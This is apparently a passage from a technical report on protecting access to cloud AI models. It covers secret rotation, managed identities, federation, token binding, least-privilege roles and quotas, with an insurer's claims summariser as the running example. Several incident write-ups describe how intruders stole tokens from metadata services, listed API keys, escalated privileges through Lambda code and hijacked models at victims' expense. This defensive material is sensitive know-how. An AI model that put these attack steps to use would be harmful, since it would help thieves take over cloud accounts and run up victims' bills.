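The calculation overstates the benefit of rotation in some ways. Leaks may not happen at random moments. A developer is probably most likely to commit a secret by mistake while setting it up, when nearly all its life remains. A thief can also use a client secret to get a token just before the secret is rotated, then use the token for up to an hour or so afterwards, which cancels much of the benefit of hourly rotation. The formula also assumes a single leak, but if malware is still running on the developer's laptop, it will copy the new secret too.

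### The case for rotating on a schedule

Microsoft tells Foundry customers to rotate their API keys regularly. The argument for doing this without any sign of a leak is that owners miss many leaks, and a company that rotates only when it has evidence of theft will never replace a secret whose theft it has missed. Truffle and GitGuardian found that many exposed secrets still work years later, which suggests that owners either miss the leaks or fail to act on them.

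Scheduled rotation also helps only if the secret is replaced before the thief has finished using it. The evidence on how quickly thieves act is mixed. Permiso's intruders took about 40 days to use the models heavily, whereas Jet Night's supplier ran up its victim's bill within hours. Rotation works best against the theft of old copies, such as some in backups or on a former employee's laptop. A thief may not find these for years, and by then the secret will no longer work.

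Another premise is that replacing the secret shuts the thief out. This is roughly true of the summariser if its service principal has permission only for inference, because the thief cannot create a credential that outlasts the stolen one. The premise is much less safe when the secret carries management permissions, and the Trivy attackers kept their access through a rotation that Aqua Security carried out to remove them.

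The benefit of rotation also has to outweigh its risks. Every change can cause an outage, and if people rotate secrets by hand, someone has to copy the new secret and might paste it into a chat message. But a team that changes its keys every quarter knows which programs use them and can replace them quickly after a leak. This practice at replacing keys may be the best reason for a 90-day schedule, since the schedule does little to stop thieves who act fast.

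Clutch rejects the argument. It concluded from its experiment that traditional rotation "solves nothing", and it says in its announcement, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, that rotating every 30, 90 or 120 days gives a false sense of security. Clutch sells security for software identities, and its own results do not support such a strong claim. Nobody tried the keys on seven of the sites for at least a day, so daily rotation would have disabled those keys first. Clutch is close to right that monthly or quarterly rotation seldom prevents a first use, but it gives too little weight to intruders who stay for months.

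### NIST's advice on passwords

The best-known objection to routine changes concerns passwords. NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets rules for how people sign in to government systems. The earlier edition of these rules said that services should not make people change their passwords periodically. The current edition, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is stricter. Services now must not require periodic changes, according to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, although they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

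This is because people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, as NIST explained in its FAQ on the earlier edition. When the time comes, they often make a small, predictable change, such as increasing a number at the end. Someone who has the old password can then guess the new one, while the organisation believes it is safer than it is.

Applying this rule directly to client secrets would be a mistake. NIST defines a password as something a person chooses and memorises or records, and *NIST SP 800-63-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues) describes the guidelines as covering users such as employees, contractors and private individuals. NIST's *Change Log* mentions authentication between machines only as a possible topic for future revisions. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, Ryan Galluzzo,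 a co-author of the guidelines, has said that non-human identities may be the next great challenge and will need new controls.

The reasoning against regular password changes does not apply well to client secrets either. Entra ID generates them at random, so the hundredth is as hard to guess as the first, and knowing an old secret doesn't help a thief guess the new one.

Part of the objection still applies, because people usually run the rotation. A team that dislikes the work may give its secrets the longest lifetime available, or leave the old secret active in case something breaks. A compliance log can then show a quarterly rotation while the old secret still works. NIST's requirement to change a password after a compromise applies unchanged to machine secrets, and it matters more than the schedule.

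### A platform that leaves rotation to its users

AI4EOSC, a European platform on which scientists train and run AI models, does not enforce secret rotation (Heredia, López García et al., *AI4EOSC*, 2025). Users choose a secret's lifetime when they create it and can revoke it at any time. The platform keeps secrets in a vault and supplies them to jobs when needed, so they are never exposed in plain text to the underlying infrastructure. It also logs each secret's creation and revocation.

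The arrangement suits one of the platform's main uses, federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each participant's software connects with its own token. If one participant's contributions start to differ sharply from the others', which can be a sign that someone is trying to corrupt the model, the operator can revoke that token immediately without interrupting the other participants. A scheduled rotation would disrupt all of them and probably come too late to stop the suspicious one.

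Heredia and colleagues tested the platform's speed and scale but not its policy on secrets, so their results don't show whether optional rotation leads to more stolen credentials or fewer. The main risk is that a user picks a long lifetime for a secret and then forgets about it. Truffle's five-year-old keys suggest that many users would do this.

A platform could limit this by setting a maximum lifetime for secrets. The insurer can similarly set the summariser's client secret to expire after a few months. If the developers forget to replace it, the summariser stops working and the claims handlers complain the same morning, whereas nobody would notice a missed rotation if the secret lasted for years.

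## Managed identities and other ways to avoid stored secrets

With a managed identity, the cloud platform manages the credentials, so the insurer's developers have no secret to rotate or that could end up in a public repository or an old backup. Software that runs outside the cloud can get much the same benefit from workload identity federation, in which one system accepts short-lived tokens from another.

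### How an application gets a token without a secret

Suppose the summariser runs on an Azure virtual machine, a rented computer simulated in software. Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* sets out the procedure, which for the summariser would go like this:

1. An administrator turns on a managed identity for the virtual machine. Azure creates a service principal for it in Entra ID and issues a certificate.
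2. Azure gives the certificate to its Instance Metadata Service, a small web service that programs on the machine can reach at a fixed local address. Nobody can reach that address from outside the machine.
3. The administrator gives the service principal a role in Foundry, as for any other application.
4. When the summariser needs to call the model, it asks the metadata service for a token and names the service it wants to use.
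5. Azure uses the certificate to get an access token from Entra ID and returns the token to the summariser.
6. The summariser attaches the token to its request, and Foundry checks the token and the role in the usual way.

The request in step 4 contains no password or key. Azure grants it because it comes from the machine the summariser runs on.

According to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*, a managed identity's certificate is valid for 90 days and Azure replaces it after 45. Microsoft warns that these internal details may change. The long interval matters little because developers never receive the certificate.

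The metadata service introduces a new risk. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker can sometimes trick a web application into fetching an address the attacker chooses, which could be the metadata service's. As a precaution, Azure rejects token requests that lack a particular header, as Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* explains. A tricked application would not normally add that header.

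AWS and Google Cloud work in a similar way. An application on an AWS server collects temporary credentials for an IAM role from a local metadata service. AWS automatically supplies new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to its *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. The second version of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a session token before it can read anything. In *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1*, AWS encourages customers to turn off the first version. Google Cloud's metadata server issues tokens for the service account attached to a machine.

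### Identities for one resource or several

Azure has two kinds of managed identity. A system-assigned identity belongs to a single resource, such as one virtual machine, and Azure deletes it along with that resource. A user-assigned identity exists separately, and an administrator can attach it to several resources.

Sharing one managed identity among several resources reduces the number of role assignments an administrator has to make. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* gives the example of four virtual machines that all need access to two storage accounts. This takes eight role assignments if each machine has its own system-assigned identity, but only two if they share one identity.

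The disadvantage of a shared identity is that a thief who breaks into one of the four machines gets all of that identity's permissions. The logs show which identity made a call but not which machine, so Microsoft recommends system-assigned identities for customers who need to know which machine it was. A shared identity is also easy to forget, because it stays in the directory until somebody deletes it by hand.

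If the insurer runs four copies of the summariser, they all need the same permission and can reasonably share an identity. Sharing that identity with the program that searches the claims archive would be a mistake, because the summariser, and anyone who broke into it, would gain access to the archive.

### How long the tokens last

The sample response in Microsoft's managed identity instructions shows the usual token lifetime of about an hour, but its timestamps date from September 2017. According to the more recent FAQ, Azure caches managed identity tokens for around 24 hours per target service, and customers cannot force an early refresh. Microsoft also describes "long lived tokens" of up to 24 hours, for services that keep checking a caller's access while the token is valid. The insurer should check the expiry time in its own tokens and, until then, assume that a stolen one could work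 for a day.

Deleting a managed identity prevents new tokens, but Microsoft says Azure's role system still accepts existing ones until they expire.

Removing permissions can also be slow. If the summariser gets its permissions through membership of a group, Entra ID writes the membership into the token, and a change may take several hours to take effect. Microsoft recommends assigning permissions directly to the identity when changes need to take effect quickly, a choice the insurer has to make before a theft.

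### Federation for software outside the cloud

A managed identity works only on Azure resources and only within one organisation's directory. The insurer may also run software elsewhere, such as automated tests on GitHub's servers or a copy of the summariser in its own data centre. These machines have no Azure metadata service, so in the past they would have needed a client secret or an API key.

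Many of them can already prove who they are to some other system. GitHub can give each automated job a signed identity token containing claims, which are statements about the job such as the repository and branch it came from. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, can issue similar tokens in a company's own data centre. Federation lets the software exchange this token for one that the AI service accepts:

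1. An administrator tells the AI service which outside issuer to trust and how to check its signatures.
2. The administrator writes a rule stating which claims a token must contain and which account its holder may then act as.
3. When the software runs, it gets an identity token from its own platform and sends it to the AI service.
4. The AI service checks the signature and the claims, and returns a short-lived access token.

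Nobody stores a shared secret, but the rule for accepting tokens needs as much care as a stored secret would. If the insurer's rule accepts a token from any repository in its GitHub organisation, anyone who can run a job in even the least important repository can call the model. OpenAI advises customers to match token claims exactly where they can. Even with an exact rule, a thief who steals a developer's GitHub token may be able to change the approved job so that it sends the thief its access token.

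### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer in place of static keys

Companies that buy models directly from their developers have usually relied on API keys. Anthropic made federation generally available for its Claude models on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). With federation, Anthropic accepts tokens from Azure managed identities, AWS roles, Google Cloud, GitHub, Kubernetes and other issuers that follow the same standard. The summariser could use its Azure identity to call Claude without an Anthropic key.

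An administrator sets how long Anthropic's access tokens last, from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* adds a second limit based on the identity token that the workload presents. If *L* is the lifetime in the rule and *R* is the time left on the identity token, both in seconds, the access token lasts for

max(60, min(*L*, 2*R*)).

Under the default rule, an access token lasts 40 minutes if the identity token has 20 minutes left. The rule limits how long access can continue after the identity token expires.

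By default, software can exchange most identity tokens only once, so a thief cannot exchange a copy of a token that the summariser has already exchanged. If the thief exchanges it first, the summariser's own attempt fails and Anthropic's console records the reuse. This gives the insurer an early sign of the theft, provided somebody looks into the error.

OpenAI also offers federation for its API and, in beta, for its coding agent Codex. An administrator can give tokens issued under a particular rule fewer permissions than the underlying account has. An insurer that runs two programs under one account could therefore give them different access, although OpenAI recommends a separate account for each.

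Both companies still issue API keys, and an old key can remain in use after a migration. Anthropic's software libraries use an API key instead of federation when both are present, so an application can appear to have migrated while it still signs in with the key. Codex uses federation first. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key everywhere, check which credential the application is using, and then delete the key from the account. If a customer skips the last step, the old key still works, as it does after an unfinished rotation.

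Anthropic's *Authentication* still lists API keys as suitable for prototypes, scripts and servers where the customer controls how secrets are stored. Such keys are also common in the tools that connect AI agents to other services. The security company Astrix analyzed 5,205 open-source connectors of one popular type and found that more than half relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth (cited in Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*).

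### Moving the summariser to a managed identity

The insurer could turn on a managed identity for the summariser's virtual machine and give that identity permission for inference only. The developers would then replace the code that reads the client secret with a Microsoft library that requests tokens from the metadata service. Once the logs show the model calls coming from the new identity, they would delete the client secret and disable the old service principal.

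| Theft | With a client secret | With a managed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the application's configuration file in a public repository | The thief can sign in as the summariser | Impossible, because the file contains no credential |
| Malware copies the configuration file from a developer's laptop | The thief can sign in as the summariser | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Someone finds the secret in a log, a backup or a chat message | The thief can sign in as the summariser | Impossible, because there is no secret to record |
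| A former employee has kept the secret | The former employee can still sign in | Impossible |
| An intruder copies an access token from the running application | The token works for about an hour | The token works until it expires, possibly for a day |
| An intruder runs code on the summariser's machine | The intruder can copy the secret and use it anywhere until someone replaces it | The intruder can request tokens while inside and use each one elsewhere until it expires |
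| Someone steals the Foundry resource's API key | The thief can call the models | The thief can still call the models, unless the insurer disables API keys |

The first four rows cover most of the ways credentials leak, including the commits that GitGuardian counts and the forgotten keys that Truffle Security found still working after five years. None of those thefts requires the thief to get into the insurer's systems. If the insurer uses a managed identity, the thief usually has to get in, which is a big improvement even though the attacks in the last three rows are still possible.

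A developer's laptop is still a risk, because Microsoft lets developers use their own computers and user accounts to test applications that rely on managed identities. Malware on the laptop may find the developer's sign-in where it once found the application's secret, and the developer may well have wider permissions than the summariser.

### Code inside the workload

Any program on a virtual machine can request a token from the metadata service, and Azure does not ordinarily check which program made the request. Microsoft calls the machine the "security boundary" of the identity. An intruder who can run code on the summariser's machine can request the same token as the summariser, then copy it to another computer. Entra ID's conditional access policies do not cover managed identities, so they cannot prevent this.

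Employees can cross the same boundary without breaking in. A developer with no access of their own to the claims archive can still read it if they are allowed to run code on a machine whose identity has that access. Microsoft points out that someone with permission to attach the identity to another machine can do much the same. The insurer therefore needs to treat permission to run code on a machine as permission to do anything the machine's identity can do.

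In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) use activity records from Azure Kubernetes Service to reconstruct such a theft from a container that was running an AI model. The identity's credentials left the victim's systems 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in the container. The attacker did not need a software flaw or a way to break out of the container.

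Sharma and Sedai also found the theft hard to distinguish from normal work, because AI containers often install packages while running and have good reasons to contact the metadata service. A hostile request to that service looks the same as a legitimate one. The researchers describe the timing of only one attack, so 86 seconds may not be typical, and they do not say what the attacker did with the credentials. But even a token that lasts only an hour would have given this attacker plenty of time to use it elsewhere.

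### Restricting access to the metadata service

Azure's Metadata Security Protocol (MSP) uses a small agent on the virtual machine to identify the process behind each request to the metadata service and allow only requests from programs and users that the customer has approved. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced its general availability on 19 November 2025. Shaik advises customers to record which programs use the service, build a list of legitimate ones from those records, and only then block the rest. The protocol is off by default, so the insurer would have to turn it on.

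This would stop an unrelated program on the summariser's machine from getting a token. It would probably not have stopped the 86-second theft if the malicious package ran inside the model server's own process, because that process would be on the approved list. The insurer also has to control which packages the summariser installs.

Containers need separate attention because many may share a machine. In Azure Kubernetes Service, every pod (a group of containers that run together) can reach the metadata service by default, so the summariser's pod could request a token for any managed identity attached to the machine it runs on, including one meant for another purpose.

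Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes an option that stops most pods from reaching the metadata service, except those that share the machine's network connection. Applications then sign in through Entra Workload ID, which uses federation to give them their own identities. Microsoft does not intend the preview for production. It also does not work with some common extensions, including the one for Azure Machine Learning, so a company that uses its cluster for AI may be unable to turn it on.

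A simpler measure is to give each program its own machine as well as its own identity. If the summariser runs alone on a machine with an identity that permits only inference, an intruder on that machine can call the insurer's models but cannot get the archive program's token.

### Binding tokens to their origin

Customers who cannot keep an intruder out can sometimes still stop them from using the token elsewhere. Since 2023, the temporary credentials of an AWS server have included the server's private address and the identifier of its virtual network (AWS, *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties*, 2023). These details protect the credentials only if the customer writes a policy that compares them with the origin of each request and refuses the request if they differ.

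Certificates provide a stronger check. The issuing service records the fingerprint of the application's certificate in the token. When the application presents the token, it must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

Google Cloud uses this method for its Agent Identity, which gives each AI agent its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Unlike with ordinary service accounts, developers cannot create long-lived keys for these identities. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a policy, on by default, that makes a copied token useless outside the agent's own environment. Customers can turn it off if, for example, their agents need to share tokens. But calls between services on Cloud Run, Google's platform for running containers, still use an unbound identity token by default, according to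 Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*.

Microsoft has a similar feature for applications that sign in with a certificate, but Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* describes it as a private preview, so most customers cannot rely on it yet. Microsoft recommends keeping the private key in a hardware security chip, because a thief who copies both the key and the token will pass the check.

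Binding does not stop an intruder who stays on the summariser's machine and sends requests from there, because the requests come from the right address and the intruder may be able to use the key without copying it. But the intruder loses access once removed from the machine and cannot sell a token that works on another computer, which would be a serious obstacle for a resale service like Jet Night.

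### The Agent Authenticator proposal

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed a more ambitious form of binding that adapts passkeys for AI agents. Passkeys let people sign in to websites with a private key held on their own device. An ordinary passkey requires a person to approve every sign-in, but no one may be available to do that when an agent is working overnight.

In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and never gives them to the agent. Each key works with only one service. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use and the date its authority ends. An ordinary request then proceeds as follows:

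1. The agent asks to perform an action.
2. The software that runs the agent identifies the service from the live network connection, so nobody can trick the model into naming a different one.
3. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate. If the mandate marks the action as high-risk, the authenticator asks the person to approve it on their phone.
4. The authenticator signs the request with the key for that service.
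5. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token bound to the key.

The design also defines four levels of key protection for environments, from keys held in software at the lowest to hardware that isolates both the agent's code and its keys at the highest. An ordinary cloud workload identity, such as the summariser's, would be at the second-lowest level.

Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no tests, but concludes that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and contained the other two. In one of the three, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. Ganesan argues that there would have been nothing to collect if the keys had been in hardware. That is plausible, but Ganesan chose the incidents and judged the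 outcomes, so the analysis shows what the design is meant to do more than how well it works.

The paper acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, and that people who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. Stolen model access is a further problem, because the summariser's mandate would have to permit inference and nobody could approve each summary by hand. An intruder who took control of the summariser could run up charges within the mandate, although they could not take the key away or use it with another service.

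### The LiteLLM gateway compromise

These methods all work only if the service accepts a token from an identity the application already has. AI gateways often forward requests to services that the gateway's owner still accesses with static keys. If the insurer added models from two other companies, it might route all its requests through LiteLLM. The summariser would present a virtual key, which LiteLLM issues and can restrict, and LiteLLM would attach the provider's real key before forwarding the request.

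In August 2026 Microsoft reported an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. Microsoft concluded that the intruders probably got in by exploiting known flaws in the software. They collected credentials from the gateway's process environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. One of these was the connection string for the gateway's Azure database, which they used to copy records of the gateway's models and virtual keys. The intruders also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and set up a way to return.

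A managed identity for the host would have changed little, as the table shows.

| What the intruders could take | Would a managed identity have protected it? |
|---|---|
| Model providers' keys, from the process environment and possibly the database | No, because the keys worked without the host's identity |
| LiteLLM's master key and virtual keys | No, because the gateway issues and checks these itself |
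| The database connection string | Partly. A managed identity could replace a stored database password, but code inside the gateway could still request a token and read the same records |
| Computing power for mining | No |

The case shows how much a gateway can expose at once. Microsoft does not say how many keys the intruders took or whether anyone used them to call a model, so the harm to the victim is unclear.

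A common remedy is to move the provider keys into a vault and let the gateway fetch them with its managed identity. Microsoft's *Connecting from your application to resources without handling credentials* suggests this for services that do not accept Entra ID tokens. This approach keeps the keys out of configuration files and backups, and Microsoft recommends a managed secret store over the process environment. But the gateway must be able to read a key to use it, so an intruder who controls the gateway can also fetch the key from the vault, and the key will still work after the intruder loses access to the gateway.

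Federation would help more with providers that offer it, if the gateway software supports the token exchange. An intruder inside the gateway could still obtain tokens for Claude or OpenAI's models, but once the insurer had removed the intruder, the last token would expire within the lifetime the administrator had set, typically an hour or less. With static keys, the insurer would have to find and replace every key the gateway held.

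In another intrusion from the same report, attackers altered RAGFlow, a system that searches documents and passes them to a model, so that it sent the attackers each new provider key that someone entered. Rotating the keys before cleaning the system would have given the attackers the replacements. It is safer to rebuild the system first and then issue new keys, though the old keys may have to be disabled in the meantime.

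Microsoft advises companies to protect AI gateways as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets. It recommends keeping management pages off the internet, limiting what the gateway can read in its database, and allowing outgoing connections only to the services it needs. It also recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. If the summariser's virtual key had a limit of £500 a month, a thief who copied it could spend no more than that through the gateway. The limit would not apply to a thief who took the provider's own key and called the provider directly.

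## Least privilege for AI services

With a managed identity, the summariser has no secret to leak, but an intruder on its machine can still do anything the identity is allowed to do. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a catalogue entry on the abuse of Amazon Bedrock, states that to carry out the attack, the intruder must already control an identity with permission to run models.

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs, on only the resources it needs, for only as long as it needs them. The summariser needs permission only to run inference on the one Foundry resource that holds its model, but it needs that permission permanently because claims arrive every day. The developer who deploys the model needs a management role on the same resource, but only for an afternoon. A role can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. For example, permission to read every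 storage account in the company allows few actions but covers many resources.

Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Incentives explain much of this excess. If the insurer gives the summariser too few permissions, it breaks the same day and somebody complains, but extra permissions cause no trouble until someone steals its credentials.

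### What a thief could do with each Foundry role

Microsoft recently renamed Foundry's four built-in roles, replacing "Azure AI" with "Foundry", so Azure AI User is now Foundry User. The table also includes two general Azure roles, Contributor and Reader. Its entries apply if the insurer has assigned each role on the whole Foundry resource.

| Stolen role | What the thief can do directly | What API keys add |
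|---|---|---|
| Foundry User | Call models, build agents, run evaluations and start fine-tuning jobs | The thief can list the keys and keep using one after losing the role |
| Foundry Project Manager | The same, and also publish agents and give others the Foundry User role | Anyone who receives Foundry User from the thief can list the keys |
| Foundry Account Owner | Manage projects, deploy models and assign Foundry User, but not call a model | The thief can list the keys and call models with one |
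| Foundry Owner | Everything in the rows above | The thief can keep using a copied key after losing the role |
| Azure Contributor | Manage resources and deploy models, but not call a model or assign roles | The thief can list the keys and call models with one |
| Azure Reader | Look at settings | Nothing |

The last column is based partly on the full role definitions that Microsoft published in December 2025, before it renamed the roles. The Azure AI User definition included permission to list keys, and Microsoft says the renaming did not change core permissions. The insurer's administrators can check whether the role still has this permission by opening its details in the Azure portal.

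Microsoft calls Foundry User the least-privilege role in Foundry, but the role allows far more than the summariser needs. Its definition covers every data-plane operation in Azure's AI services, including one that lists the secrets stored in a project's connections to other services. If the insurer had connected its claims archive to Foundry with a stored password, a thief with this role could probably read it.

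The Foundry Account Owner role includes no runtime permissions, but managers who hold it can assign themselves the Foundry User role, according to Microsoft's sample set-up for a large company. Separating model management from model use therefore helps keep honest employees to their own jobs, but it delays a thief by only one step. The role assignment does leave a trace in the administrative log.

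The scope of Foundry User matters. In the same sample set-up, developers get Foundry User on a single project and Reader on the resource above it. API keys belong to the resource, and an Azure role does not extend above the scope where an administrator assigned it, so a thief with a developer's sign-in should be unable to list the keys. Microsoft's looser getting-started instructions assign Foundry User on the whole resource, both to the person setting up the project and to the project's managed identity. Azure makes both assignments automatically if that person can assign roles, so a team that accepts the defaults gives a workload identity the role across the whole resource.

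### A role for the summariser

Microsoft gives inconsistent advice on which role to assign to an application that only calls a model. Its Foundry documentation recommends the Foundry User role for inference and warns against roles whose names begin with "Cognitive Services". An architecture guide on Microsoft's community site recommends assigning one of those roles, Cognitive Services OpenAI User, to the application's managed identity, scoped to the single resource that the application calls.

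The second recommendation is much closer to least privilege. According to Microsoft's *Integrierte Azure-Rollen für KI + Machine Learning*, the Cognitive Services OpenAI User role does not allow listing keys, deploying models or starting fine-tuning. But besides generating text, the holder can make images and video, use OpenAI's Assistants interface and view uploaded files.

A custom role could be narrower still. Azure has a separate data-plane permission for creating chat completions with a deployed OpenAI model, and the summariser may need nothing else. Someone with the Owner role would have to create the role, and the developers would have to test it, because a missing permission would stop the summaries. If the insurer moved to another company's model, the summariser might need a different permission.

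### The agent-building role that can read keys

A single easily overlooked permission can make a custom role broader than its description suggests. Microsoft's current Foundry documentation gives an example of a custom role "to only allow building Agents". The role's data-plane permissions cover only operations on agents, but its control-plane permissions include listing API keys.

Suppose the insurer copies this example for a program that builds agents, and a thief steals the program's client secret. The thief signs in, lists the keys and attaches one to a request. Foundry doesn't check roles on requests that carry a key, so the thief can call any model on the resource and start fine-tuning jobs, which the role was supposed to prevent. The agents service doesn't accept keys, but the role already gives the thief access to agents.

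The example also has customers assign the role at subscription level. At that scope, the permission covers the keys of every Foundry resource in the subscription, including other teams' resources. Removing the role later does not disable a key the thief has already copied.

The insurer could delete the key-listing permission from its copy of the role. That is worth doing, but Azure combines the permissions from all of an identity's roles, so a second role could restore the permission. Other people and programs may also hold Foundry User or Contributor. The restriction to agents is reliable only if the resource stops accepting keys.

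### Disabling API keys

Customers can turn off access by key, which Microsoft calls local authentication. Microsoft describes three ways for an administrator to do this: change the setting on one existing resource, set it in the template that creates a new resource, or apply an Azure policy to a whole subscription or resource group (a set of resources that a customer manages together). The change takes effect after a few minutes. Foundry then refuses any request that carries a key, including a key copied from an old backup or public repository.

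Several things can stop working:

- Programs that still use a key fail until their developers give them an identity and a role. At the insurer, this could include the two test programs that share the summariser's old key.
- An AI gateway that holds the Foundry key can no longer forward requests to Foundry.
- Tools from other companies may accept only a key, in which case the insurer has to replace them or put them on a separate resource.
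- Some administrators lose access to the models. Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI shows that the Cognitive Services Contributor role lets its holder copy keys but not call a model through an Entra ID sign-in. These people need a runtime role if calling models is part of their job.

The insurer can find most of the affected programs before turning off keys. Graeber found that Azure's logs record no identity for calls made with a key, so the administrators can look for calls with a blank identity and trace each one to its owner. Including a month-end in the search would be sensible, because some programs run only then. If something important still fails after the change, the administrators can turn keys back on within minutes.

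Foundry Account Owner and Azure Contributor can both change a resource's settings, so a thief with credentials for either role could re-enable keys and then copy one. A subscription-level policy prevents this if the insurer configures it to block the change rather than only report it. The thief would then need permission to alter the policy, which neither role includes.

### Storm-2949

In May 2026, Microsoft reported an intrusion that tested this kind of restriction. The intruders, whom Microsoft tracks as Storm-2949, were after an organisation's data rather than AI. They took over several employees' accounts, probably by posing as IT support and persuading people to approve multifactor prompts during a password reset. Some of those accounts had privileged roles in Azure.

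Missing permissions stopped the intruders twice. Early on, they tried to add a credential to a service principal, which would have given them access that did not depend on the employees' accounts, but the account they were using lacked permission to do so. Later, they ran a script on a virtual machine to get a token for the machine's managed identity and read secrets from a vault, but the identity had no permission to read them.

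The intruders then found that one of the stolen accounts had too broad a role, Owner of a particular vault. In four minutes they changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, including database connection strings and identity credentials. Microsoft believes that one of these secrets let them into the organisation's main web application, their target from the start. If the insurer kept other companies' model keys in such a vault, the same role would expose those keys.

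The intruders also used permission to list storage account keys, then used those keys to download large amounts of data over several days. In other web applications, they used a management operation that returns a deployment password. Both permissions resemble key listing in Foundry, because they give someone who may only manage a resource a credential for using it. When the insurer reviews its roles, it should look for every operation that returns a key, password or token, whatever the role is called.

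Microsoft's description of the attack is good evidence that a missing permission can stop an intruder who is already inside. It also shows the risk of applying least privilege unevenly. After the attempt on the service principal failed, the intruders took over three more accounts and eventually got the data through roles that nobody had narrowed.

### Limited permissions that led to full control

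A role can also grant more access than it appears to if it lets the holder act on other identities. Sysdig investigated an intrusion in which someone found AWS access keys in a public storage bucket. The keys belonged to an IAM user with read-only access to most of the account and restricted permissions in Bedrock. Sysdig thinks the victim created the user to automate Bedrock tasks through AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand.

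The leaked keys belonged to a user who could change the code of an existing Lambda function. That function ran with its own role, which evidently had permission to manage users. The intruder replaced the code with a script that created new access keys for an administrator, and went from the leaked keys to full control in under 10 minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. The intruder then moved between 19 identities and used the victim's models.

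AWS responded that its services had operated as designed, and its recommendations included least-privilege access. The victim had limited access to some extent, since the user whose credentials were stolen was not an administrator. But anyone who can change a program's code can use all of that program's permissions. The insurer should therefore treat every person and build system that can edit the summariser's code as having the summariser's role.

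### One administrator key on AWS

In a case that the security company Fortinet published in September 2026, the intruder did not need to find a way around any restriction. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, summarises the case, and Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence organisation, has reprinted much of Fortinet's report. The victim had leaked an IAM access key with AWS's AdministratorAccess permissions. The intruder took three steps:

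1. They created a new IAM user.
2. They subscribed to one or more AI models through AWS Marketplace, where customers accept the terms for paid products.
3. They ran the models at the victim's expense.

The key allowed any action on any resource in the account, and it never expired. If the victim had limited it to running one model, the thief could still have used that model, but could not have subscribed to others or created a user that would outlast the key.

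Fortinet says that intruders in this kind of attack often also create a long-term Bedrock API key for the new identity. It advises customers to treat long-lived keys with broad permissions as one of their most serious risks and to use temporary credentials wherever they can.

### Forbidding services that nobody uses

Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes an earlier attack, in November 2024, that began in much the same way. Using stolen keys for an IAM user with administrator access, the intruder tried to run Bedrock models but failed. The intruder then created a new user with permission to run them and tried to accept the models' terms, but this also failed, as did attempts with two more new users.

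The victim had a service control policy, a rule that an organisation sets centrally to cap the permissions of everyone in its member AWS accounts. If the policy forbids running Bedrock models, neither an administrator of a member account nor any identity the administrator creates can run them. The intruder had full control of the account but could not change the policy, because the organisation managed it from outside the account.

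Wiz advises organisations that don't use Bedrock to deny access to it everywhere, and those that do to allow only specific members. This is one of the easiest defences against LLMjacking, because forbidding an unused service disrupts nobody. It also guards against intruders who switch on AI services in accounts that had none. Azure policies can similarly block the creation of resource types not on an approved list, and Google Cloud lets an organisation restrict which services its projects may use.

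A rule that lists forbidden services has to be updated as new ones appear. AWS's quarantine policy for leaked keys did not at first cover Bedrock. In Permiso's 2024 experiment, AWS applied the policy on 1 August, and within days intruders were making thousands of model calls. AWS added several of the relevant operations to the policy on 2 October, SC Media reported. A list of permitted services avoids this delay, but somebody has to update it whenever a team wants to use a new service.

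The insurer cannot forbid Foundry altogether, because the summariser needs it. It could give the summariser a separate Azure subscription and block AI resources in all the others. An intruder in any other subscription could not then start an AI service. An intruder who reached the summariser's subscription could still run its model, so the insurer would have to rely on quotas there.

### Quotas and spending limits

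Providers usually measure a quota in tokens per minute, where a token in this sense is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. If *q* is the quota and *p* is the price per token, the most that a thief can spend in a day is

*C* = 1,440 × *q* × *p*,

because a day has 1,440 minutes.

Suppose the summariser handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day, each claim takes 20,000 tokens, and the model costs £4 per million tokens. Normal use is then 8 million tokens a day, which costs £32 and averages about 17,000 tokens a minute during working hours.

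| Quota (tokens per minute) | Compared with average use in working hours | Most a thief could spend in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 times | £288 |
| 500,000 | 30 times | £2,880 |
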